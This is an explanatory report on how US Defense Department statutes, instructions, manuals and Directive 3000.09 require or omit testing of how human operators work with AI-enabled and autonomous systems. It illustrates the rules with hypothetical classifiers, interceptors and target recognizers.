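# Operator Testing in the Pentagon's Rules for Evaluating Military AI

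## Who tests military AI, and under which rules

The US Department of Defense tests weapons and other equipment before it fields them, and in recent years it has written rules and guidance for testing systems that contain artificial intelligence. Some of those rules require testers to check the software and also to have the soldiers, sailors or analysts who will use the system do realistic tasks with it. Testers must then measure how well the people and the machine perform together.

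The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office that issues guidance on testing AI, gives an example of what can go wrong when an operator misunderstands an AI system. A classifier labels the vehicles in a video feed and always returns its best guess, but the operator believes it can also return "I don't know". When the classifier labels a school bus a personnel carrier, the operator sees no sign of doubt and accepts the label.

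This can happen even if nothing in the software is broken. A typical classifier scores every label on a fixed list and returns the one with the highest score. If the list has no entry for "unknown" and the developers set no minimum score, even a vehicle unlike anything in the training data gets a label. Developers usually test such a model by running it over footage whose contents they know and counting the correct labels. The school bus would count as one error among many, and the resulting accuracy figure, say 95 percent, could be perfectly right. An operator who knows that the classifier always returns a label has a reason to look again at an odd shape, and will catch some of the 5 percent it gets wrong. An operator who expects it to flag objects it can't identify will catch fewer, perhaps none, even though the algorithm and its accuracy are the same. A test without an operator cannot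 find this problem, because it lies in what the operator believes about the machine.

### Developmental and operational testing

Most Pentagon testing is either developmental or operational. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes developmental testing as work that contractors and the government both do, to get feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. Its purpose is to find faults and check the design against its specification. Only the government conducts operational testing, which evaluates whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. (Live-fire testing, a further category, measures how well systems survive attack and how lethal they are.)

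Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions" of weapons, equipment, munitions or their key components, to determine whether they are effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". The definition also covers the evaluation of the results. The reference to "typical military users" is the legal basis for testing with operators. Neither an accuracy score nor a demonstration by the manufacturer's best engineer involves such users. Simulated users are not enough either, because tests that rely only on computer models, simulations or documents do not count as operational testing under section 4171, as summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*.

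The Pentagon implemented the statute in Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). It defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions, so the test covers the crew and the machine together. Suitability, roughly whether forces can keep using the system satisfactorily in the field, includes the human-system interface, manpower and training. The contractor's employees may take part only to the extent that they will also operate, maintain or support the system in real deployments. That restriction matters a good deal for the classifier, because the engineer who built it knows that it always outputs a guess and would be unlikely to make the operator's mistake.

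Operators become more involved in operational testing as a program advances. An early operational assessment can consist of an analysis of documents and early data, so a program can have an "operational" assessment without any operator using the system. Later operational assessments have trained units use pre-production systems "to the maximum extent possible". Initial operational test and evaluation, which precedes full-rate production or full deployment, must use trained operators in dedicated field tests under realistic combat conditions. Follow-on tests then check how later changes have affected performance, and Instruction 5000.98 calls for more dynamic follow-on testing of systems that keep changing, such as AI-enabled ones. Programs in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route to fielding, hold operational demonstrations.

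### Operators in the loop of a test

Human systems integration (HSI) is the Pentagon's broad term for designing, developing and sustaining technology so that its users can do their tasks efficiently, effectively and safely. The fields that Instruction 5000.98 lists under HSI range from human factors engineering and training to habitability, so the term covers sleeping quarters as well as the legibility of displays.

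Human-machine teaming is the special case in which a person and a machine pursue the same goal, both affect the situation, and coordinate their actions. The CDAO's classifier probably doesn't qualify. It labels and the operator decides, but nothing in the example lets the operator's decision change what the classifier does next. If the software pointed the camera at a vehicle again whenever the operator marked it as uncertain, the two would be coordinating and could fairly be called a team.

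In operator-in-the-loop testing, the people who would use a system try it on realistic tasks, so the result reflects how person and machine perform together. The term is easily confused with the "human in the loop" of debates about autonomous weapons, which usually means that a person must approve each attack. Either can exist without the other. Testers can run a targeting aid through thousands of recorded clips with no operator present, even if an operator approves every strike when the aid is in use. For a weapon that selects and engages targets without further intervention once activated, testers can still find out whether the person who chooses where and when to activate it understands what it will do. Instruction 5000.98 adds to the confusion by listing "human-in-the-loop simulations" among its kinds of modeling, where the phrase refers to a simulation with a live person taking part.

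Developmental testers can involve operators too. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental test and evaluation, lists human systems integration, human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" among the areas to test during development, to avoid costly rework later. Calibrated trust is close to what matters in the school-bus case, where an operator should rely on the classifier as much as its performance in the conditions at hand justifies, and no more.

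### Who does what

Testing starts with the program manager, the official responsible for developing, producing and sustaining a system. The manager charters a test team, which must include system users and human systems integration (HSI) and behavioral analysts alongside the testers. The manager must also find money and time for testing. For AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the manager also appoints a "trusted agent", who helps the test organizations identify datasets for independent tests. Independent data is useful partly because a developer who has already seen the test data can tune a model to it.

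The services' operational test agencies plan and run the operational tests. They include the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. According to a history from the National Academies Press, this arrangement began in the early 1970s, when the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to designate field commands for this work. The commands were to be independent of both the developers and the eventual users, and to report directly to the chief of staff.

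Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the director's office) in 1983. DOT&E sets the policy for operational testing, monitors and reviews the tests, approves the plans for systems under its oversight, and reports on those systems to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The services run the tests. DOT&E's staff and the service's agency each analyze the data independently, so an important program should have its test results analyzed twice. The U.S. Code gives the director some protection from the people whose systems are being tested. The director is independent of acquisition officials and can give views directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval. A president who removes the director must tell both houses of Congress why.

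The same law keeps DOT&E out of developmental testing, except to give advice. The under secretary for research and engineering sets policy for that testing, approves developmental test plans for one top category of programs and advises on others. This split is awkward for operator testing because a false belief like the classifier operator's is easiest to correct early, by changing the display or the software, and at that stage DOT&E, whose mandate names typical users, can only advise. Instruction 5000.98 partly addresses this problem. It directs operational testers to observe developmental tests and use what they can of the data.

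The CDAO issues guidance, methods and best practices for testing AI, and works with the other two offices on common tools. In May 2024 it announced frameworks for model testing, human-systems integration (HSI) testing, systems integration testing and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). Instruction 5000.98 gives the CDAO no role in approving test plans.

### The test strategy and the oversight list

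A program commits to particular tests, measures and resources in its test strategy, formally called a Test and Evaluation Master Plan or Test and Evaluation Strategy. Manual 5000.100, the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), treats the strategy as an agreement between the program manager and the testers. The test team starts it alongside the plan for buying the system and updates it as major decisions come up. Its central part is an "integrated decision support key", which matches each decision, such as whether to go into full production, with the measures and data needed to make it.

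The strategy also has to cover HSI, for which the manual lists user workload, usability, situational awareness, capacity for responsible use and user trust. At this stage, a program decides whether to plan for catching a mistake like the school bus. If the strategy doesn't include a measure of what operators believe about the software's output, the planners of later tests have little reason to book crews and range time to find out.

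DOT&E checks the strategy only if the program is on the oversight list, which covers programs whose operational test plans DOT&E must review and approve. A program on the list submits its final documents at least 30 days before the test or decision they support, and operational testing cannot begin until DOT&E has approved the strategy, the test plan and the resources. Major defense acquisition programs, as defined by statute, are on the list. DOT&E can add others because of their cost, strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or the critical warfighting capability they provide. The Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering adds programs to the same list for developmental oversight, and that office's website now calls it an "engagement list".

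DOT&E's oversight list has shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives 237 programs in fiscal 2021, 265 in 2024 and 173 in 2025, the year the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to cut its staff. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that GAO found completed tests, cancellations and mergers among the causes, along with DOT&E's judgment that it no longer needed to watch certain programs. In February 2026, the list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programs. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reports a drop from 251 to 152. Its totals differ from GAO's, but both counts show a drop of more than a third. POGO also reported in August 2026 that DOT&E had removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, and that links to the oversight lists had become harder to reach.

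### The documents and their ranks

Statutes outrank the Pentagon's own rules. Below them are directives, which set policy and assign responsibilities; instructions, which in this field add procedures; and manuals, which carry out the policy in detail. Each issuance cites its authority. Manual 5000.100, for example, cites Instruction 5000.98 and Directive 5141.02, which concerns DOT&E. Guidebooks and frameworks rank last, and GAO describes such test guidance as generally not binding.

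Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, comes from the policy side of the Pentagon. Its definitions are in dispute, and Tan (2026) argues for updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The older general rule on testing is Instruction 5000.89 (Department of Defense, 2020), which both the under secretary for research and engineering and DOT&E signed. Instruction 5000.98 has since taken over its operational and live-fire material. The newest guidebook is the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers systems that remove human operators or greatly reduce their role.

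| Rank | Document | Date | Issuer | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | U.S. Code, Title 10, section 139 | 1983, amended since | Congress | DOT&E and the definition of operational testing |
| Directive | 3000.09 | January 2023 | Under secretary for policy | Autonomy in weapons |
| Instruction | 5000.89 | November 2020 | Research and engineering, with DOT&E | Testing in general, now mainly developmental |
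| Instruction | 5000.98 | December 2024 | DOT&E | Operational and live-fire testing |
| Manual | 5000.100 | December 2024 | DOT&E | Test strategies |
| Manual | 5000.101 | December 2024 | DOT&E | Operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems |
| Framework | CDAO framework on HSI | Announced May 2024 | CDAO | Testing how AI works with its users |
| Guidebook | AI-enabled systems | February 2025 | Research and engineering | Developmental testing of AI |
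| Guidebook | Autonomous systems | September 2025 | Research and engineering | Developmental testing of autonomy |

Instruction 5000.98 refers to the manual on AI as 5000.97, while Manual 5000.100 refers to it as 5000.101. The number to use is 5000.101; 5000.97 is also the number of an instruction on digital engineering.

The department also adopted "War Department" as a secondary title after a presidential executive order, as MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Issues New IT Category Management Policy* notes, and recent issuances use the new style. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) is a "DoW Manual", and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists an April 2026 amendment to a "DOWI", formerly a DoD Instruction. The test rules and guidebooks in the table still use the DoD name.

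## What Directive 3000.09 requires of operators' judgment and controls

Directive 3000.09 outranks every other Pentagon document in the table, and it is the one the president has ordered the department to rewrite.

### Which text is in force

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the most recent update to January 2023. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It ordered yearly reviews of the directive and gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue a new update, a deadline that passed on September 3.

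Whether the department met the deadline is unclear. Tan still called the update pending on July 24. In mid-August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still dated 3000.09 January 25, 2023, and showed no later change. No news of a reissued directive seems to have appeared by early December, but the department could have issued one quietly. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over the summer to ask what was going into the update. He had received no answer when the news site NOTUS covered the dispute in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The latest known version is therefore the 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

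The memorandum gives some idea of where a new version of the directive could go. It requires AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon might meet that definition if someone watches its strikes and corrects its settings afterwards. The 2023 directive concerns judgment over the use of force itself, which is different and probably harder to show. Under the memorandum, testing should assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. These are all properties of the AI system rather than the person using it, although another clause orders a training curriculum for personnel. The memorandum assigns the Secretary of War, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and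 the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods, and mentions neither DOT&E nor the CDAO.

The memorandum does not include the words "human judgment," but the update may still keep them, since the Secretary decides the wording. Outside proposals have dealt more with definitions than with operators. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for counting targeting software as part of the weapon.

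### How testers can check for judgment

The 2023 version of the directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The requirement applies to the weapon's design, and no provision requires a person to approve each shot.

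Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than that. One told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive doesn't contain that phrase, and it defines autonomous weapons to include those that need no operator input after activation. The official's statement is true only if the person who activates the weapon counts as being in the loop.

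The directive attaches conditions that testers can check, although nobody can test "appropriate" directly. Testing, training, doctrine and procedures must together give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The weapon must be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small, and it must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

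Testers can check the condition about time and area by comparing what the weapon did with the area, period and targets the commander wrote down before the trial. Suppose an operator sends a munition to search a valley for enemy radars for twenty minutes. A strike on a radar in the next valley, or a strike after twenty-five minutes, counts against the weapon. If the munition can no longer determine its position and prompts the operator to decide whether to continue, it has behaved as required.

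This comparison only works if testers know what the operator had in mind. The glossary defines an "unintended engagement" as force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Suppose the operator thought the search would stop at minute ten, but at minute eighteen the munition strikes a radar that a friendly unit has since set up in the valley. The software log shows the right kind of object, in the right place, within the programmed time, but the strike was still unintended by the directive's definition. Testers would have to ask the operator to find out why.

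### Interfaces, training and DOT&E's duties

One of the directive's three requirements for the interface between operator and weapon is that it be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing clearly which actions the operator must perform and which ones the system will. Testers can check this by pausing a trial and asking the operator what the weapon will do next. The word "trained" makes the requirement easier to meet, because even a confusing display can pass if operators get enough training. Relying on training isn't necessarily bad, since few people could read a fighter cockpit without it, but a good result holds only for operators with about the same training as those tested.

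The interface must also provide "transparent feedback on system status". A tester could cut off a sensor during a trial and time how long the operator takes to notice. But a system's status doesn't show how reliable its outputs are. The classifier that labels a school bus a personnel carrier is running normally, so a status display could correctly show no fault. A separate provision calls for technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. That should help an engineer investigate the error afterward, but it may do little to help the operator catch it at the time.

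The third requirement is for clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions. Testers can time a shutdown from the operator's decision to the moment the weapon stops, but the directive sets no maximum time. The closest it comes is in its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, whose operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapons program would have to work out its own limit in seconds from that standard.

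The military services and other components that develop the weapons must certify that they have trained operators in each system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that operators can exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. They must also review the training periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand what the autonomy does and where its limits are, including when an enemy interferes with it. Attendance records might be enough to support the certification, but showing that operators understand the weapon requires questioning them or watching them use it, and the directive prescribes no method for either.

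DOT&E does not certify operators, but its duties concern them indirectly. It oversees the development of standards for realistic operational testing, which cover what data programs must collect and how they retest after changes, and it sets standards for collecting data after fielding. It also approves test plans and, for weapons under its oversight, evaluates whether testing gives sufficient confidence that the program has minimized the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, along with malfunctions, software errors, jamming and decoys. DOT&E therefore can't complete that evaluation with software results alone, and it has the authority to include operator measures in its standards.

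Directive 3000.09's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It doesn't require eliminating them, since a weapon that never fired would be safe but useless. The directive gives no number for "acceptable."

### The reviews before development and before fielding

Certain autonomous weapons need approval from top officials before formal development and again before fielding, in a process called senior review. The directive exempts several defensive and non-lethal uses, and the deputy secretary can waive the process when the military need is urgent. Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for major programs, and after the preliminary design review for others. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests or exercises.

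| What officials verify | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officials | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design incorporates the capabilities needed to allow it | Capabilities, interfaces, doctrine, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow it |
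| Interface | No separate item | Understandable to trained operators, with status feedback and clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions |
| Training | No separate item | Adequate, periodically reviewed, and in use by operators and commanders to understand the autonomy |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and have shown that programmers can correct the system quickly |
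| Time and area limits; risks to non-targets | The design keeps to the limits, and design and concept of use account for the risks | No separate item |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Before development, a program can meet the requirement on human judgment with a design and a description of how forces would use the weapon. A veto button and a screen that shows the next target could count as "necessary capabilities" even if no crew has ever used them. Before fielding, officials must verify a demonstration that covers the equipment, doctrine and training together, which is the closest the directive comes to requiring operator-in-the-loop testing. If a crew lets a bad engagement go ahead because its instructors taught it that the weapon would wait for approval, a working veto button isn't enough for the program to pass.

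However, the directive doesn't specify who runs the demonstration, how many operators take part, how experienced they should be, or what result would be good enough. An undemanding reviewer might accept a demonstration by a few of the developer's own staff on a quiet range. DOT&E and the CDAO each have a representative on the working group that supports the reviewing officials, so people who know about testing could object. Outsiders can't tell whether they have, because officials have repeatedly declined to say which weapons go through the process (DefenseScoop, 2023).

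Oddly, officials verify the items on time, area and risks to non-targets before development, when they have only a design to examine. The list for the review before fielding has no matching items, although by then crews have presumably used the weapon and testers have results. The directive's general policy still requires testing to give confidence that engagements stay within the intended limits, and the fielding review includes a broad item on realistic performance. A careful reviewer could use either to check whether the design worked as intended, but the list doesn't require this check.

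### What the testing section leaves out

Section 3 of the directive sets testing requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them or whether they are on an oversight list. It requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational tests that include analysis of unanticipated behavior. Programs must repeatedly test the weapons' resistance to cyberattack. If a weapon contains AI, testers must verify that the AI is as robust as its design requires and that programmers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Any change to the weapon after initial operational testing requires further tests to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features.

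The stated aim of Section 3 is to minimize failures, and the directive's glossary lists faulty human-machine interaction as one cause of failures. Yet the section never uses the words "operator" or "human," and it contains no measure of workload, understanding, or how often a crew catches the weapon's mistakes.

Section 3 doesn't specify anything for testers to measure about operators. It requires operational testing, which by statute involves typical military users, so a crew will be present at the trials. One could argue that the section therefore doesn't need to mention operators, but testers can have a crew at the console and still record only hits, misses and faults.

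The gap probably matters most for retesting. Suppose a targeting aid used to display a prompt whenever its two best labels scored almost the same, and an update removes the prompt to save time. Every safety feature still works and the accuracy is unchanged, so the software passes. But operators have learned that no prompt means one label clearly scored highest, and now the prompt never appears. Section 3 directs testers to use automated tools such as modeling and simulation whenever feasible to check changed software. Those tools are quick and thorough, but they can miss this problem because it comes from habits that operators formed with the previous version.

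Testers could easily extend one of Section 3's requirements to crews. When an update creates a new "operating state", roughly a new mode such as searching or tracking, DOT&E can direct tests to characterize how the system behaves in it. If the update changes how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need follow-on operational testing. A tester with a list of those states could stop a trial ten times, ask the operator which state the weapon is in and what it can do next, and count the wrong answers. This would require little beyond the trial itself, but the directive doesn't include it.

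### An operator with two seconds to veto

Weapons that defend against incoming missiles make "appropriate levels of human judgment" hard to define. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* discusses two of them, the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System. Both date from the 1980s and can detect and fire at a threat faster than any human. Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon tasked with updating the directive in 2022, wrote the piece with Lauren Kahn, a former adviser in the Pentagon's policy office.

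A hypothetical interceptor of this kind fires at an incoming object unless its operator vetoes the shot within two seconds. The operator has to notice the object on the screen, read its label, decide that the weapon is wrong and press the button. If noticing and reading take a second and a half, half a second is left for the decision and the button. If four objects arrive together, the operator has an average of half a second per object for all four steps. That may be enough time to act on something the operator already knows, such as that a friendly helicopter is due from the north at that minute, but it is hardly enough to find out anything new.

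So most of the judgment has to come earlier, when a commander decides whether to switch on the automatic mode, which directions it covers and where friendly aircraft will fly. The directive allows for this, since it refers to the judgment of "commanders and operators", and the review before development covers judgment in the weapon's "planning and employment processes". Program officials could reasonably argue that an interceptor with a nearly useless veto still allows appropriate judgment, as long as the people who turn it on know what it will do.

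To see whether the veto adds anything, testers would need to include objects that the crew should veto. If every object is hostile, a crew that never vetoes gets a perfect score. Suppose a trial has 90 hostile objects and 10 friendly ones, and the interceptor will fire at all of them unless the crew vetoes. A crew that never vetoes is right 90 times. A crew that vetoes 8 of the friendly objects and, by mistake, 5 of the hostile ones is right 93 times. The scores differ by only three points, but the first crew would have shot down ten friendly aircraft, while the second would have shot down two and let five attackers through. Which result is better depends on what those attackers would have hit. Testers should therefore report the veto rates for friendly and hostile objects separately, here 80 percent and about 6 percent. If the two rates are the same, the crew's vetoes don't depend on what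 the target is.

Testers could then repeat the trial with a ten-second window. If the crew catches eight friendly objects in ten seconds but only one in two seconds, the veto is not a real safeguard at the speed of combat. Testers would then learn more by having a friendly flight change its route and watching whether the crew takes the weapon out of automatic mode before the aircraft arrive. The directive requires none of these trials. It also exempts interceptors that defend crewed ships and bases in this way from senior review, so their programs need not demonstrate judgment to top officials.

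An operator who has time and uses judgment can still make a decision that turns out badly. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion. He authorized them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No machine had rushed him or made the decision for him. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed what happened. A test that scored only outcomes would fail a leader in his position and pass an operator who approved everything and was lucky. A better test would vary the evidence, for instance by having one sensor contradict the others in half of the runs, and check whether the operator's decisions change with it.

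### The dispute over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise, and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. The objection that nobody defines "appropriate" is correct. The directive's glossary has 17 entries, including "materiel" and "operating state", but none for "human judgment" or its appropriate level. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, only repeat the word when they require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". If no one has fixed the level, a program can choose how much judgment its weapon allows and then report that the amount is appropriate.

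Horowitz told NOTUS that the drafters deliberately wrote the directive's current version to be adaptable to new technologies. His article with Kahn for the Council on Foreign Relations describes autonomy as a spectrum that depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it, so the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. On that view, any fixed level of human judgment would be wrong for some weapons. Requiring a person to approve every shot would disable a missile defense system against a large salvo, but a rule loose enough for missile defense would be reckless for a weapon that hunts people in a city.

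Ramos, who is far more skeptical of autonomous weapons, also supports a standard that varies by setting. He accepts that they may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is little clutter. In close ground combat, he wants a person to make the lethal decision, because a figure at a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire, and soldiers have to tell which from context. He and the drafters disagree about how much judgment certain settings require, but neither would require the same level for all weapons.

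The drafters seem right that one definition wouldn't fit every weapon, but that only partly answers the objection. Courts also apply flexible words like "reasonable", which gain meaning because judges publish their decisions and later judges follow them. Senior review could clarify "appropriate" in the same way if outsiders could see which designs passed, which failed and why. Because the decisions are hidden, program managers and legislators have little to go on except the word itself. The Pentagon could fix much of this without a general definition by requiring each program to state in its test strategy which decisions people must make, how long they have to make them and what trial result would show that the arrangement works.

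### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Because 3000.09 is a directive, the executive branch can rewrite it at any time, as the June memorandum shows. Senators have tried to put parts of it into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had added a provision meant to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. By July, a Senate panel had taken the next step and approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

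According to NOTUS, the Senate version would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. It would also forbid planning attacks with AI without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive applies that phrase to the design of weapons. The bill would extend it to attack planning, which can involve software that only recommends targets, and Horowitz and Kahn don't count such software as a weapon. The school-bus classifier could come under such a law if a planner used its labels to choose targets. But the bill doesn't spell out what the judgment would look like, so the term would remain undefined if Congress enacted it.

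The bill would write some of the directive's protocols for fully autonomous weapons into law. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and give Congress details of its AI safety testing. If those details are specific enough, legislators might learn for the first time whether crews took part in the tests and what testers measured about them. NOTUS mentions no requirement to measure operators' performance.

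Even people who want Congress to act disagree about how much detail belongs in a statute. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota warned that innovations can make a new AI policy outdated within six months. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference with a law enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force. In October, he and Kahn criticized the Senate draft for dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation" of autonomous weapons and AI. Horowitz's two positions are compatible if the law states the principle and leaves the methods to the Pentagon, but then the Pentagon would also decide what "appropriate" means.

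The Senate version had not reached the floor when NOTUS described it, and Horowitz and Kahn still called it a draft in mid-October.

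## What the operational test manual requires testers to measure about operators

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which DOT&E issued in December 2024, lists what testers must measure about operators. Directive 3000.09 has no such list. The manual covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It applies to far more than weapons, but it doesn't yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning.

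The manual seems to be in force as DOT&E first issued it. In July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the original date and no amendments. The manual may change, however, because DOT&E promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. GAO had also concluded in December 2025 that the Pentagon needed to update its testing policies to support modernization.

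### How operators count toward the verdict

Operational testers must judge whether a system is effective and suitable, and officials use that judgment to decide on production or fielding. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) ties effectiveness to what the equipped unit can do. *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) requires each program's test strategy to include measures of both effectiveness and suitability, and for AI it refers planners to Manual 5000.101. That manual adds three subjects that must inform the testers' judgment: the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI; safety, interpretability and security; and human-machine integration.

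Manual 5000.100 lists usability, user trust and user workload under suitability, along with transport and storage. Manual 5000.101 counts human-machine integration toward effectiveness as well as suitability. That seems right, because an operator who accepts a wrong label can destroy the wrong vehicle, which is a failure of the mission.

However, these evaluations only have to "inform" the verdict, and the manual doesn't specify how much weight they carry. Testers could rate a system effective even after finding that crews rarely catch the software's errors. That rating could be correct if the same crews did worse with their old equipment.

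### Tasks, usability and accuracy

The manual lists eight things to evaluate under human-machine integration. A hypothetical target recognizer for an armored vehicle illustrates the data needed to evaluate each one. In images from a thermal camera, the software draws a box around each object it classifies as a vehicle and labels it enemy or friendly. The gunner checks the label before the crew fires.

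The list starts with the tasks the system takes part in. Testers need a detailed account of what the system should do, how, and what might prevent it. The manual explicitly counts the human as part of the system here. For the recognizer, testers would write down each step from searching to firing, who or what performs it, and how long it may take. Observers would then watch video of the crews to see whether they work that way. The designers may have expected the gunner to search the whole scene and treat the boxes as hints. If gunners are looking only inside the boxes after an hour, nobody is searching for the vehicles the recognizer misses.

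Usability covers the user's experience, the interfaces and how user-friendly the system is. Testers can time how long a gunner takes to dismiss a false box, count wrong button presses, and check whether the boxes hide part of the target. They can also use a questionnaire to ask, for example, whether the gunner found the alerts annoying enough to turn off.

The manual describes accuracy in two ways. In the list, it is how often "the DoD system correctly performs its assigned tasks", which should include the crew's part if the human belongs to the system. In the glossary, accuracy for an AI-enabled system is the percentage of correct predictions or classifications the model makes over a dataset.

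The two can give different results. If the recognizer labels 90 of 100 vehicles correctly, a crew that corrects six of the ten wrong labels and overrules three right ones ends up with 93 correct. A crew that corrects one wrong label and overrules four right ones ends up with 87, fewer than if it had accepted every label. By the glossary's definition, accuracy is 90 percent in both cases, and a program could report that figure without mentioning that the second crew made the results worse.

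The same item also covers how often the system performs unintended tasks and how quickly it responds to inputs. For example, the system might swing the turret toward a box when the gunner had only asked for a label. Testers could record that the recognizer draws its box within 0.3 seconds. The manual explicitly calls only for the system's response time, but testers would also want to know when the gunner finishes checking the label, perhaps five seconds later, because an enemy crew can shoot the whole time.

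### Two meanings of workload

The item on accuracy ends with workload, which the manual describes as a measure of "how much work the system can handle". But human factors specialists use the word for the demand a task places on a person. If the recognizer can process 40 vehicles a minute but the gunner can check only eight, a tester who follows the manual's wording could record 40 without measuring how many the gunner can check.

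On a more generous reading, the system includes the human, and the work it can handle is whatever the crew and the recognizer can manage together, here eight vehicles a minute. That number would be useful, but it still wouldn't measure demand. Two gunners might both check eight vehicles a minute, one comfortably and the other with no attention left for the radio. The second is likely to fail first when something else goes wrong.

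This is probably a drafting mistake with limited consequences. Manual 5000.100 requires measures of "user workload", and the AI manual adds to those measures without replacing them. DOT&E's annual report also uses the word in its ordinary sense, stressing the workload, fatigue and frustration that operators experience. Still, someone who wrote a test plan from the AI manual alone could leave out the gunner's workload, and the glossary wouldn't help because it doesn't define the term.

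The test strategy must also include model metrics such as precision and recall, which can give planners an early idea of how much work the gunner will have. Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. If there are 50 enemy vehicles on the range and the recognizer boxes 45 of them along with 30 other objects, recall is 90 percent, precision is 60 percent, and the gunner has to reject two of every five boxes. Suppose the developers then make the recognizer more sensitive, so that it finds 48 of the 50 vehicles but also boxes 72 other objects. Recall rises to 96 percent and precision falls to 40 percent. The gunner now has to check 120 boxes instead of 75 and reject three of every five. Only a test with crews can show whether they hit more enemy vehicles after this change.

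### Prediction, confidence and surprises

Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does. They could show a gunner a scene with the boxes hidden, ask which vehicles the recognizer will mark, and then reveal the boxes. If half of the vehicles get a box, a gunner who is right about 18 of 20 in clear weather and 10 of 20 in fog does no better than guessing in fog. The manual includes situations outside the system's expected performance envelope, so fog belongs in the test even if the developers never promised the recognizer would work in it. To test interpretation, testers could ask why a box appeared and see whether the gunner can tell a hot engine from a sun-heated rock.

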